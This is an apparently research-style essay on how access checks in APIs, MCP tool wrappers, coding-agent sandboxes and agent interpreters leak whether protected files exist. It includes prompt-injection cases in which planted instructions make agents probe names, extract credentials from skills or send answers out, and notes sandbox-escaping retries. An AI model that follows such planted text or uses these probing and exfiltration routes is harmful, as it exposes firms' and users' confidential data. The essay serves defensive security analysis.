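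A tester could adapt the method to a file sandbox. One program would create or remove `harlow.txt`, and a second program, running under Landlock, would try to open it. The second program would get EACCES if the file exists and ENOENT if it doesn't. But the tester would have to specify that the file's existence is secret, because sandboxed programs are often supposed to detect changes to shared files. Specifying what is secret is easier with namespaces, because their purpose is to separate particular resources.

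### Using language models to find side channels

With all these methods, someone must decide what to measure. In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave part of this work to a language model. Their system, SCAgent, looks for ways an ordinary iPhone app could learn what the user is doing in other apps. The observing app makes only calls that iOS allows, so SCAgent doesn't study refused requests.

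SCAgent first looks for activities that a user might want to keep private. A model-driven agent explored Android versions of popular apps, and SCAgent analysed 1,433 possible actions. Xu and colleagues selected 18 to study in detail, including turning on pregnancy tracking in the health app Flo. They measured all the leaks on iPhones.

SCAgent uses a model to read system documentation and propose side channels, ten at a time. A verifier, which uses the same model, checks whether each proposal agrees with the documentation and whether a background app could make the measurement. SCAgent then tests the proposed channel on a small set of recordings and accepts it if a classifier using the channel identifies the activity at least twice as often as random guessing would. The model uses the verifier's reasons for rejecting proposals to write the next batch, and the search stops when SCAgent accepts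 fewer than 20% of a batch.

With Gemini 3 Pro, SCAgent accepted 39 of 80 proposals. The other 41 failed for these reasons:

| Reason for rejection | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Too little difference between activities | 30 |
| Not available to an app in the background | 7 |
| Blocked by the iOS sandbox | 3 |
| Duplicate of another proposal | 1 |

Xu and colleagues attribute to hallucination the proposals that iOS would block, because the model assumed that an app could do something it couldn't. Most rejected proposals could be measured but weren't informative enough. Grok 3 produced 19 accepted channels from 50 proposals. They report 34 from 60 for GPT-4o, but their accepted and rejected proposals for that model total 70, so its yield is uncertain. Companies have since released newer versions of all three models, which may perform differently.

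The 41 rejections are errors SCAgent caught, so they don't show how many of the 39 accepted channels were false positives. A channel needs only 2% accuracy to pass, twice the 1% expected from random guessing among 100 websites. If the check used 100 recordings, a channel that revealed nothing would still have about a 26% chance of passing by getting at least two guesses right. Repeating the check on new recordings would remove most such channels.

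Later tests on separate recordings give stronger evidence that some channels work. Readings of free disk space alone were enough to identify which of 100 apps the user had opened, with 93.1% accuracy, and which of 100 websites, with 71.7% accuracy. Apps and websites write temporary files in different patterns, so each changes the amount of free space differently over time.

Combining channels raised accuracy to 98.1% for apps and 96.7% for websites. When Xu and colleagues excluded every channel known from earlier iOS studies, accuracy was still 95.0% for apps and 90.1% for websites. On a recent version, iOS 26.4.2, the full system was 82.0% accurate for apps and 96.5% for websites, but the app result came from only one test recording per app. Xu and colleagues reported the channels to Apple in January 2026.

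The search cost about 22 cents in model fees for each batch of ten proposals. A similar system could read an API's documentation and suggest requests that might reveal hidden records, such as creating a record with a name that another user may have taken. The iOS results don't show how well this would work, but a tester could check each suggestion on two copies of the API, so a false suggestion would waste some time without producing a false report.

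### What each method misses

Each method compares only some of what an observer can learn, so a system can pass one test and fail another:

| Method | What it compares | Example of a leak it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EvoMaster's existence test | 403 and 404 responses to GET requests | a duplicate-key error when a user creates a record |
| AuthProbe's existence probe | status codes for forbidden and missing records | two 404 responses with different text |
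| DifFuzz | time, memory or response size | two different errors that have the same length and cost |
| Themis | cost under a model of the program | a difference that arises outside the model, such as a cache hit |
| dudect and RTLF | response times | two different error codes that take equally long |
| KIT | results of system calls | a difference in time alone |
| SCAgent | signals recorded during different activities | a channel that the model never proposes |

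CRoCS also notes that dudect finds nothing if two inputs take different paths through the code but the total time is the same. The malicious kernel in the SGX attack could distinguish such paths. A test result therefore applies only to observers who can measure no more than the tester did.

Even together, these methods would leave most states untested. A database that records which of 20 possible clients have a matter has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible states, which form about 550 billion pairs. A tester can reduce the number of pairs by comparing only those that differ by one client. If no single change affects the responses, no combination of changes can, because a series of single changes can turn any state into any other. This still leaves 20 × 2¹⁹, or about 10.5 million, pairs to compare for every sequence of requests.

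In practice, testers use their knowledge of the code to choose a few pairs they think matter. When the policy changes, as it did when Google made the list of installed Android apps private, they have to update the list of protected facts and review any differences they had dismissed as harmless.

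## Does wrapping agent tools around existing APIs reproduce the leak?

To open a file, an AI agent built on a language model writes a request, such as `read("clients/harlow.txt")`. A tool wrapper carries out the request through an existing API or command and returns the result as text. Many of these APIs predate the limits developers now want to place on agents, so developers often add the access check in the wrapper. Whether this repeats the mistake in the law firm's first file tool depends on where in the wrapper they put the check.

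Suppose the firm gives Ana an AI assistant with a `read` tool. The assistant may read the `public` folder and Ana's own matters, but nothing that belongs to other lawyers. A programmer could build the tool in five ways:

1. **Name check.** The wrapper compares the requested name with a list of allowed folders, and refuses everything else before it looks at the disk.
2. **Resolve, then check.** The wrapper finds the file that the name refers to, then checks whether that file is in an allowed folder.
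3. **Service account.** The wrapper fetches the record through an account that belongs to the tool and can read every lawyer's matters. It then returns the record only if Ana may see it.
4. **Pass-through.** The wrapper sends the request with Ana's own login and returns whatever the API returns, including errors.
5. **Sandbox.** The agent writes a command such as `cat clients/harlow.txt`, and the wrapper runs it in an operating-system sandbox.

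The table shows what the agent sees if the programmer writes each design in the most direct way.

| Design | Forbidden object exists | Object does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name check | denied | denied |
| 2. Resolve, then check | denied | not found |
| 3. Service account | denied | not found |
| 4. Pass-through to GitHub | 404 | 404 |
| 4. Pass-through to JFrog's default | 403 | 404 |
| 5. Sandbox using Landlock | EACCES | ENOENT |
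| 5. Sandbox using a mount namespace without the folder | ENOENT | ENOENT |

Designs 2 and 3 create the leak in the wrapper's own code. Designs 4 and 5 leak only if the API or the kernel does.

### Why a name check reveals nothing

The name check gives the same answer in both columns because of how the wrapper computes it. Let r be the request and p the policy. The argument has three premises:

1. The wrapper uses only r and p to decide whether to refuse.
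2. The policy p is the same in any two states that differ only in protected state.
3. The wording and timing of the refusal also depend only on r and p.

One such state might have a Harlow file and another might not. The policy is the same in both, so the wrapper refuses the request in both or in neither. If it refuses, the response is the same in both, and the agent can't tell which state it is in.

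The second premise fails if the policy contains a secret. Suppose the firm writes a separate rule for each sensitive client, and one of them blocks `clients/harlow.txt`. The wrapper refuses that name without touching the disk, but `clients/mercer.txt` matches no rule, so the wrapper looks for it and returns "not found". The agent learns about Harlow from the rule instead of the file. A list of allowed folders avoids this because the wrapper refuses every path outside those folders in the same way.

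The third premise can fail when a programmer tries to make the error more helpful. The wrapper might refuse `clients/harlow.txt` based only on its name, then look up the file's owner so that the message can tell Ana whom to ask for access. The message then depends on the file, even though the decision to refuse didn't.

Even if all three premises hold, they cover only the refusals. The agent might also have a search tool that counts matching files in every folder, and its counts could still leak protected information.

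The argument also doesn't show that every other design leaks, but a programmer whose code looks up the file first has to check that every error and response time matches. The firm can avoid that work by keeping Ana's matters in a folder such as `matters/ana`, so the name alone shows who may read them.

### Symbolic links

Symbolic links can make a name check unsafe. If `public` contains a link called `old` that points to `/srv/clients`, the name `public/old/harlow.txt` passes the check because it begins with an allowed folder. The operating system then follows the link and returns `/srv/clients/harlow.txt`, so the agent learns that the file exists and gets its contents.

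This fault has occurred in servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools. *CVE-2025-67366* (2026), in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a server that checked each path before resolving links, then followed the links when it read the file. The MCP project's own reference file server had a related flaw. Until a fix in July 2025, links inside allowed directories could give access to unintended files, according to *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities.

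The OSV entry also mentions prefix matching, another weakness in name checks. A wrapper that only tests whether a path starts with `/srv/public` will also accept `/srv/public-drafts`. The wrapper has to compare whole folder names.

An attacker needs a way to place the link. A report on another MCP file server (Openwall, 2026) gives the example of a synced directory containing a link that an attacker planted. An agent that can run commands might also create the link.

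The usual fix is to resolve links and then check the real path. According to the Openwall report, the reference server now does this for each entry when it searches folders, and two other MCP file servers took similar precautions. This protects file contents, but resolving a link can itself read protected state.

An older copy of a file server's code in Glama's *Filesystem MCP Server*, a page in a directory of MCP tools, shows how the existence leak can return. The code handles a path in this order:

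1. It compares the name with the allowed directories, and returns "access denied" if the name is outside them.
2. It resolves any links in the path.
3. If the file doesn't exist, it resolves the parent directory, in case the agent wants to create a new file there.
4. If the parent doesn't exist either, it returns "parent directory does not exist".
5. Otherwise, it checks whether the parent's real location is allowed.

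A direct request for anything in `clients` ends at step 1, so it reveals nothing. But suppose the firm keeps a folder for each client, and the agent requests `public/old/mercer/new.txt` through the link. If there is no Mercer folder, the request ends at step 4. If the folder exists but doesn't contain `new.txt`, the request reaches step 5, where the code should refuse it for a different reason. The agent could use the same link to test any number of client names. This is an inference from the order of the code, not a reported vulnerability.

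A wrapper can follow links without creating this leak. The text of the link `old` is in `public`, so the agent is allowed to know that it points to `/srv/clients`. If the wrapper resolves the path one folder at a time, it can refuse as soon as it reaches a link that leaves the allowed folders, before it looks at anything outside them. The refusal then depends only on the request, the policy and facts the agent is allowed to learn. Those facts are the same in both states, so the argument for the name check still works.

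This approach has drawbacks. The wrapper will refuse a link that leaves `public` and later comes back, even though the final file is allowed. The programmer also can't use an ordinary function that resolves the whole path at once. The wrapper must open the file during the same walk, since another program could otherwise swap a folder for a link after the check but before the read.

Internet names present a similar problem, because an approved name can lead to an address inside the firm's network. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional network policy for Codex, the company's coding agent, that blocks a name if its lookup fails or leads to a non-public address. If Ana allows all public sites and the agent tries `harlow.internal`, Codex should block the request whether or not that name exists on the firm's network. The agent could learn whether the name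 exists only if the two refusals differed in wording or timing.

### Service accounts

A service account can create a leak that the API doesn't have. In the firm's PostgreSQL database, row-level security hides Ben's Harlow matter from Ana. The wrapper in design 3 queries the same database through an account that can read every row:

| Who sends the query | Harlow (Ben's client) | Mercer (no record) |
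|---|---|---|
| Ana | no rows | no rows |
| Service account | Ben's row | no rows |
| Service account, after the wrapper checks Ana's rights | denied | not found |

The database protects Ben's row from Ana, but the query now comes from the wrapper. The wrapper has to apply Ana's restrictions itself, and its programmer may not know that the database hid the row's existence as well as its contents. The Android services that revealed which apps were installed had the same weakness, because they had wider access than the apps that called them.

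Services that adjust their errors to the requester lose this protection too. GitHub doesn't hide a private repository from a service account that has access to it. Amazon S3 returns its more informative error to a service account that can list the bucket, and a wrapper that passes that error on may reveal something to the agent that S3 would have withheld from Ana.

Search results can leak information even if the wrapper never returns "denied". Suppose Ana's assistant searches for "merger" and asks for ten results at a time. The service account finds ten matters, the wrapper removes seven that belong to other lawyers, and the assistant receives three results and a link to the next page. If the API always fills a page before it starts another, the assistant can work out that seven hidden matters mention a merger. It can repeat the search with the name of a client or of a company that might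 be for sale.

Response times can also reveal the size of a forbidden document. If the wrapper downloads a 20-megabyte file at 100 megabytes a second before it checks Ana's rights, the refusal takes about 0.2 seconds longer than it would for a missing file. With the 1 ms of random variation in the earlier example, the assistant could detect the delay from a single request.

A service account is practical because the tool needs only one login and can work while Ana is away. Some older systems may also have no separate accounts for individual lawyers. But with a service account, the wrapper has to reproduce every rule the API would have applied to Ana, including rules about what errors may reveal.

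### Using the user's own login

A pass-through wrapper avoids this because the API knows that Ana is asking. Let a(s, r) be the API's responses to Ana's requests r in state s, and let the wrapper convert each set of responses with a fixed function g. The agent sees g(a(s, r)). If the API has noninterference with respect to Ana, then a(s, r) = a(t, r) for any two states s ~ t, and therefore

g(a(s, r)) = g(a(t, r)).

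The wrapper can't reveal anything that the API doesn't, as long as the only protected data it uses is the API's response to the current request. A cache shared between users would break this condition. If the wrapper stored Ben's results and used them to answer Ana faster, she could learn what he had been reading.

The wrapper inherits the API's leaks for the same reason. If the API returns 403 for Ben's matters and 404 for unused numbers, a wrapper that passes on both codes lets the agent tell which matters exist. The wrapper can hide that difference by converting both codes to one message, but it can't easily hide a difference in response time.

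Although this design protects other people's data from Ana, it doesn't protect her own data from her agent. Suppose she lets the assistant read all her matters except a confidential one for Harlow. Her login can read the Harlow record, so the API returns it and the wrapper has to enforce the restriction. If the wrapper fetches the record and then refuses to pass it on, the agent gets "denied" for Harlow and "not found" for an unused name. Ana's login then causes the same problem as the service account, because it has more access than the agent should have.

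This could harm the firm even though Ana already knows about Harlow. An attacker could put instructions in a document that make the agent test names and send the answers elsewhere. Before choosing whose login to use, a developer therefore has to decide whether the policy is meant to keep secrets from the user or from the agent.

### Sandboxes in coding agents

Coding agents often run shell commands, and several vendors confine these commands with operating-system sandboxes. On macOS, Claude Code, Codex and Cursor all use Seatbelt, Apple's framework for sandbox profiles. On Linux they differ:

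| Agent | Linux mechanism | How it blocks reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | bubblewrap | denies reads of paths that the user lists |
| Codex | bubblewrap and seccomp | masks existing files that match a pattern |
| Cursor | Landlock and seccomp | replaces ignored files with unreadable copies |

Bubblewrap uses mount namespaces to control which files a command can see. Seccomp limits the system calls a program can make.

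By default, these sandboxes restrict writing more than reading. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, sandboxed commands can read the whole computer except for certain denied directories, and the sandbox is off until the user enables it. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a description from April 2026, Codex's Linux sandbox makes the whole file system visible but read-only, then adds folders where the agent may write. An agent that can read a folder learns nothing new from an error about a file in it, so the existence leak matters only when a user blocks reading.

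#### Codex

According to OpenAI's *Sandbox*, Codex users can block reads by exact path or by a name pattern such as `**/*.env`, which covers files that often contain passwords. On Linux, Codex searches for matching files before it starts the sandbox and masks those it finds. On macOS, it passes the pattern to Seatbelt as a rule about names, according to OpenAI's notes on the feature.

The Linux method probably reveals which files exist. The user's policy depends only on names, but the sandbox enforces a list of files found on the disk, which breaks the second premise of the argument for the name check. A masked file's name should still be in its folder, so an agent could distinguish it from a missing file by requesting the name or listing the folder. OpenAI doesn't claim that masking hides a file's existence.

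Codex can't create a masked placeholder for every missing file, because a pattern such as `**/*.env` matches an unlimited number of names. It does something similar for protected paths that the user's policy names exactly. If such a path doesn't exist in a writable folder, Codex mounts `/dev/null`, a device that discards anything written to it, at the first missing part of the path. This stops the agent from creating the path, but the agent might still be able to tell the device from an ordinary file.

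Blocking a whole folder should work better, because an empty folder mounted over `clients` hides every name in it. If the user then reopens `clients/ana`, as Codex allows, only that name should reappear.

The same setting may behave differently on macOS. A Seatbelt rule covers every matching name, but a missing file could still return ENOENT if the kernel looks for the file before it applies the rule. On Linux, Codex can also use Landlock as an older fallback, but only for policies that its earlier format can express. A read restriction that Landlock enforces would have the leak Noack demonstrated.

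#### Cursor

Cursor users can list files in `.cursorignore` that the agent should ignore. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland et al., 2026) describes how the Linux sandbox places an extra layer over the user's project and replaces each ignored file with a copy that Landlock prevents the agent from reading or changing. It reports that finding and replacing these files is the slowest part of the Linux sandbox.

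Presumably, an ignored file fails with EACCES and a missing one with ENOENT. Landlock can't block `stat()`, so the agent could probably confirm that the copy exists without opening it. It could also learn the original's size and modification time if the copy preserves them.

Cursor also tells the agent which sandbox restriction caused a command to fail. A missing file isn't a sandbox failure, so this message could distinguish a blocked file from a missing one more clearly than the error codes do.

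Developers may not be able to rely on the restriction. In *Documentation feedback*, a Cursor forum post, a user reports that Cursor's documentation still said `.cursorignore` couldn't block terminal commands, although its blog and forum replies said it could. The user had seen the sandbox enforce it, but needed documented behaviour for a company's security review.

#### Claude Code

An agent in Claude Code can open the same file in several ways. The sandbox covers shell commands, but the built-in Read tool follows separate permission rules. If Ana blocks `clients` only in the sandbox settings, the Read tool can still open the Harlow file. If she instead adds a rule against reading `clients` to the permission settings, Claude Code also applies it to the sandbox. Neither setting restricts local MCP servers, which run with the user's full access.

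Claude Code applies permission rules before a tool runs. For shell commands, it decides based on the command's text and, in one mode, a second model's judgement. A refusal based only on the text resembles a name check, so it probably doesn't reveal whether the file exists. If the command passes and the sandbox then blocks it, the response depends on how the sandbox hides the file. Anthropic's documentation doesn't specify which error a denied path returns, so the sandbox could reveal whether the file exists even if the permission rules don't.

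When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude can also ask to run it again without the sandbox. If the user has already allowed that type of command, it runs without a prompt, and the agent could then read the file it had been testing for. Users can turn off these retries.

These inferences come from the vendors' descriptions, not from tests of the products. To check them, a tester could put one file in a folder, block the folder, and have the agent request that file and a nonexistent one through every tool it has.

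### Leaks through the agent's own program

Some agents write a short program that calls several tools, and an interpreter runs it. The program can reveal protected information even if the tools return their results only to the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) discusses this problem in CaMeL, which is designed to limit the damage from malicious instructions in the data an agent reads. In CaMeL, one language model plans the work, another handles untrusted data, and the interpreter records where each value came from and who may receive it.

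Tallam and Miller describe three routes by which a secret could escape these controls:

- **Exceptions.** If an operation fails only when a secret meets some condition, the failure reveals one bit.
- **Loop counts.** If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the website's log shows the number.
- **Timing.** If a program waits for a number of seconds that depends on a secret, anyone who can time it learns the secret.

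The exception route matters most for refused requests. Suppose the assistant's program opens `clients/harlow.txt` and then sends a routine message to an outside company. If the file is missing, the exception stops the program and the company receives nothing. The company can infer the error from the missing message without seeing an error code.

Tallam and Miller suggest replacing exceptions with a result that contains either a value or an error, so the program continues either way. This works only if nothing visible later depends on the result. If the next line sends the message only when the file opened, the company still learns whether the file opened. They also recommend making the success and error paths take the same steps and the same time.

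One proposed defense limits how many times a loop can repeat when the count depends on a secret. Suppose a loop repeats as many times as a secret number from 0 to 999, with each number equally likely. Without a limit, one run reveals about 10 bits. If the interpreter stops every loop after ten repetitions, the average falls to about 0.11 bit, because almost every secret produces the same count. But an attacker who can influence the program could make the loop count match a different digit of the secret in each run. No loop would exceed nine repetitions, and three runs would reveal the whole number.

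Another of their proposals is to switch to a strict mode whenever a loop depends on a secret. In this mode, the interpreter would block tool calls that change something, or ask the user to confirm them. Even fetching a web page changes something, because it adds a line to the website's log, so the strict mode would have to cover every call that an outsider can see. They also suggest combining repeated calls into one, which hides the number of calls only if the size of the combined request doesn't reveal it.

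Their remedies for timing leaks include less precise clocks, random delays and padding each operation to its longest possible duration. Random delays would only force an observer to take more measurements, as calculated earlier. Padding removes the timing difference if the program never exceeds the chosen duration, but makes every operation as slow as the slowest.

Tallam and Miller conclude that such measures "can suppress the most practical side channels", but they didn't test any of the measures. Their references also need checking, since their citation for CaMeL points to a different paper, about poisoning language models during training. The three routes don't depend on those references, because each follows from how a program runs.

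They also recommend formally proving that the interpreter has noninterference. For the proof to cover refused requests, the interpreter would have to treat errors as data with their own restrictions. A "not found" from `clients` reveals that a client is missing, even though it contains no client's text, so the interpreter should restrict who can receive it just as it would for the file.

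## What changes when the errors are read by a language model?

An ordinary program that gets an error from an API usually checks the error code and discards the message. A tool wrapper instead passes the message to a language model, which keeps it in its context, the text it uses to write each response. Other people may see those responses, so the harm from revealing that a protected resource exists depends on who they are and what they already know.

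### Who observes a tool error

Suppose Ana's assistant requests `clients/harlow.txt` and gets "denied", whereas a missing file would have produced "not found". Several observers could learn that the Harlow file exists:

| Observer | When the error reveals something new |
|---|---|
| The model | the policy hides the folder's contents from the agent |
| Ana, who is using the assistant | she may not list the folder herself |
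| Ben, who shares the assistant with her | he may not list the folder, but can read the conversation or ask the assistant about it |
| An outsider who planted instructions in a document | almost always, if the agent can send data out |
| A technician who reads the logs | he may read the logs but not list the folder |

If Ana may list `clients`, an error about its contents leaks nothing to her when her agent receives it. But if she adds Ben to the conversation a week later, and he may not list `clients`, he can learn about its contents by reading the same error.

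The outsider has the most to gain, because he knows almost nothing about the firm's files and can choose which names the agent tries. But he needs a way to receive the answers, such as a web request from the agent to a site he controls.

Logs may contain more information than the model receives. A wrapper can give the model the same error for forbidden and missing files, yet write the real reason to a log. Requested file names can also reveal information, since a request for `harlow.txt` suggests that somebody expected that file to exist. If an outside company hosts the model, that company's staff may be able to read the errors too.

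### How an error reaches the model

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a client is the application that runs the model, and a server provides the tools. When the assistant asks for one of Ben's matters, the error takes this route:

1. The model writes a tool call, and the client sends it to the MCP server, which acts as the tool wrapper.
2. The server requests the matter from the firm's web service and gets a 403.
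3. The server puts a message such as "403: not permitted" in a tool result and sets a field called `isError` to true.
4. The client adds the result to the model's context.
5. The model writes its next answer or tool call, which can depend on the message.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, calls this a tool-execution error, a category that covers API failures, invalid input and broken business rules. A protocol error means that the request was malformed or named an unknown tool, or that the server itself failed. The specification recommends that clients pass tool-execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request. Clients may also pass on protocol errors, although these are less likely to help.

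A refusal from an API is an API failure, so a server that follows the specification reports both 403s and 404s as tool-execution errors, which are passed to the model. Reporting them as protocol errors would not reliably hide them, because the specification lets clients show those to the model too. The Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide for developers who use the official TypeScript library, nevertheless describes a protocol error as one "the model never sees". Mixing the two types could create another leak. If a server used a protocol error for missing matters and a tool-execution error for forbidden ones, the model might be able to tell them apart even if the client removed the text.

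The developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have deliberately sent more errors to the model. The November change list (Model Context Protocol, 2025) clarified that servers should report invalid input as a tool-execution error. The proposal behind the change, *input validation errors as tool execution errors*, argued that models could then fix their mistakes and complete more tasks without human help. Many of these errors are harmless, because a rule such as "the date must be in the future" doesn't depend on protected state. But if the server also checks whether a client's name is already in use, its error can reveal a hidden record, as the duplicate-key error did in PostgreSQL.

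Some errors reach the model even though nobody wrote them for it. The TypeScript library for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) catches any exception a tool throws and converts it to an error the model can read, according to its documentation. In Node.js, which commonly runs MCP servers, a failed file read throws an exception whose message includes EACCES or ENOENT. A programmer who wrote no error handling would therefore pass Landlock's two error codes to the model.

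The same documentation includes a sample tool that reads notes. If the model asks for a note that doesn't exist, the error lists the identifiers of all existing notes, and the model is expected to retry with one of them. This is useful when the user is allowed to see every note. If the law firm copied the design and used a service account, one mistyped client name could give the observer the names of all its clients.

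Existence oracles can also reveal tools and temporary objects. A server may show each user only the tools they have permission to use. If it returned "unknown tool" for an invented name but "not permitted" for a hidden tool, the assistant could check whether hidden tools exist by trying their names.

Temporary objects became more visible in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, which removed sessions. According to the protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the model a handle, such as a shopping basket's identifier, which the model includes in later calls. The specification advises servers to check the user's rights on each call and to return an error saying when a handle is unknown or has expired. A different error for another user's handle would reveal that the handle exists, which matters if handles are easy to guess.

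### Repetition and retries

An error stays in the model's context until the client removes or summarises it, so an error from the morning can influence an email the assistant writes in the afternoon. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to explain a delay to a lawyer at another firm. The draft might mention that the assistant couldn't open the Harlow file, which would reveal the file's existence to someone who never sent a request. The model may also reword the error, so searching the draft for "EACCES" or "denied" would not find it.

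An ordinary program retries only as its programmer specified, but a model can invent new requests after reading an error. If Ana asks for "the Harlow contract", the assistant might try `harlow.txt`, `harlow-ltd.txt` and `harlow-contract.txt`. Each "not found" can lead to another guess, and a "denied" confirms that a file with that name exists. The conversation can then contain several facts about `clients`, although neither Ana nor the assistant was trying to probe it. The library's documentation describes retries as intended but gives no measurements of how often models retry.

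The specification requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls. At one call a second, the earlier search through 10,000 names would take almost three hours instead of less than two minutes. The limit would make little difference to an assistant that needed only a dozen plausible guesses.

Models may also give error text too much authority and follow instructions planted in it, which threatens the integrity of the agent's work rather than the secrecy of data.

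### What agent skills print

An agent skill is a package of written instructions, usually with program code, that an agent loads for a particular task. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how skills expose passwords, access tokens and other credentials. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 skills on one marketplace, then searched their text and code to select 3,156 for testing.

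Researchers ran each skill in an isolated container with Claude Code and fake credentials, three times on an ordinary task and three times on content with planted instructions to reveal the credentials. Reviewers then examined the 1,427 skills that had behaved suspiciously and classed 437 as vulnerable through negligence and 83 as malicious.

Of the 437 vulnerable skills, 352 (80.5%) had what Chen and colleagues call information exposure, in which credentials appear in logs, debugging output or API responses. Those 352 skills are about 2% of all the skills in the sample.

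The main cause was the way agents capture program output. A developer may add a line that prints an access token to check that a login works. On the developer's computer, only the developer sees it. When an agent runs the same code, its framework captures the output and puts it in the model's context, where a user's request or a planted instruction can make the agent reveal it. One skill for Google Workspace printed the tokens that give access to a user's account, and Chen and colleagues confirmed that planted instructions could extract them. Of the 520 vulnerable and malicious skills, 394 exposed credentials through captured output.

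Planted instructions had a large effect on whether skills leaked. Of the vulnerable skills, 237 leaked in at most one of the three ordinary runs but in at least one of the three attacks. Testing with only ordinary tasks would have missed many of these.

The frameworks also capture the stream to which programs write errors, so when `cat` fails in a sandbox, "Permission denied" or "No such file or directory" can enter the model's context just as a printed token does. Chen and colleagues searched for credentials from the start, so their figures don't show how often skills reveal that a file exists. They suggest removing recognisable credentials from the output before the model receives it, but this would not stop an error message from revealing that a file exists, since "Permission denied" contains nothing that looks like a secret.

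### Measuring leaks by channel

Private data in a model's context leaks only if it reaches an observer. In *Observable Channels, Not Just Storage*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens through different outputs. They built small test agents that held private records and sent each one 30 requests designed to extract the records. They tested five models and repeated every test five times.

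The table gives the percentage of requests that revealed at least one private item, and the percentage that revealed every item the agent had retrieved for that request. Each range runs from the model with the lowest percentage to the model with the highest.

| Channel | At least one item | Every retrieved item |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs based on the agent's memory | 100% | 100% |
| Answers based on retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
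| Arguments the model writes in tool calls | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Tool results repeated to the attacker | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Leakage through the two tool channels depended heavily on the model. DeepSeek revealed at least one item on every request through both channels, while the two MiniMax models did so on 27–37% of requests. The wording of the request had an even larger effect. When Huang and colleagues kept the task but removed the wording meant to extract data, the rate fell to 3% or less for tool arguments and 7% or less for repeated results. The high rates therefore apply when an attacker words the requests, and are weak evidence of how often an assistant reveals private data by accident.

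Repeated tool results are the closest of these channels to error messages, because MCP delivers a tool-execution error as a tool result. The experiment shows that an attacker can get models to repeat private content from tool results, but it doesn't measure whether models repeat errors as readily. Huang and colleagues counted execution errors only to identify failed runs, and there were none in their main results or in the tests with milder wording. They also left the study of logs and execution traces for later work.

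The percentages come from controlled tests. The agents for retrieved documents and tools each had only five private items to draw on, so the rates in a deployed system could be very different.

Huang and colleagues also labelled 200 outputs by hand and found private information in 100 of them. The automatic check for exact matches had missed 12 of those 100. A similar check could easily miss an existence leak, because "I don't have access to the Harlow file" reveals that the file exists without quoting the error.

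### When the model's own refusal is the leak

A model can also act as the access check. Suppose the firm lists its confidential clients in the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and tells it not to discuss them. If Ana asks about Harlow, the assistant declines to answer. If she asks about Mercer, it replies that it has no information. Ana can infer from the difference that Harlow is a confidential client. The replies differ because the rule includes the secret names, as it did when a tool wrapper had a separate rule for each sensitive client.

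Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, observed refusals of this kind. They put a random 16-character code in a model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it or to confirm or deny guesses. They gave the model a routine task with a list of random three-character strings. In some trials they added a fragment of the code to the list, either unchanged or with its capital letter in lower case. The table shows how many times each model refused in 20 trials.

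| Model | Random strings only | Exact fragment added | Lower-case fragment added |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 0 | 0 |

MiMo and DeepSeek refused more often when the list contained part of the code, and this is unlikely to be chance. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce differences at least as large as 8 against 0 and 10 against 0 about 0.3% and 0.04% of the time, respectively. The extra item in the list did not by itself cause DeepSeek's refusals, because the list in the lower-case trials was just as long and produced none. MiMo's results for the two fragments are too close to tell apart, since chance would produce a gap that large about 16% of the time.

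The models don't refuse every time, so one response may not show whether a fragment is correct. An observer can repeat the request, as with a noisy timing measurement. If a model refuses 40% of requests that contain a correct fragment and none of the others, the probability of at least one refusal in six requests with a correct fragment is 1 − 0.6⁶, or about 95%.

Some of MiMo's responses left out the fragment and included text saying that it overlapped with confidential information, which confirmed the guess without any comparison. DeepSeek's refusals gave no such reason, so a reviewer who read them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

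Zoppi Serpa and colleagues describe this as an observed case rather than a systematic study. They report results for one fragment of one code, and 20 trials can miss a weak effect. If Gemini refused 10% of such requests, there would still be about a 12% chance of seeing no refusals in 20 trials.

Refusing was also less secure than completing the task. The requester had supplied the fragment, so completing the task revealed nothing about the code. The instruction to protect the code gave the models a reason to respond differently to a correct fragment, and the different response revealed that the fragment was correct.

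## How can a tool return useful errors without revealing protected state?

As with the name check, an error message leaks nothing if the tool computes it only from the request, the policy and facts the agent may learn. A developer can apply this test to each sentence of an error. "Dates must look like 2026-10-07" depends only on the request. "You may read only `public`" depends on the policy, which is safe to reveal if it isn't secret. "You may not read this client's file" fails the test if the tool sends it only when the file exists, because the message then reveals that the file exists.

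The test rules out some details that would help an agent, and developers have good reasons to want them.

### The case for specific errors

Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* advises developers to write errors that "clearly communicate specific and actionable improvements" instead of opaque codes or tracebacks (the technical output of a crashed program). An agent can then use the error to correct its request without human help.

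A vague or false error can also do damage. Suppose Ana asks her assistant to add a clause to the Harlow agreement, which only Ben may open. If the tool returns "not found", the assistant may tell Ana that the original is gone, or draft a new agreement and leave the firm with two conflicting versions. If the tool returns "denied", the assistant can ask Ben for access. When everyone at the firm already knows that Harlow is a client, the false error does more harm than revealing that the agreement exists.

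Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, similarly distinguish permission denials from missing files. They treat a denial as an error the agent can't fix, so the agent should stop and tell the user. They class a missing file as ambiguous, because the agent may need to try another path, run another command or report to the user. Returning the same error for both therefore removes information the agent could use to choose its next step.

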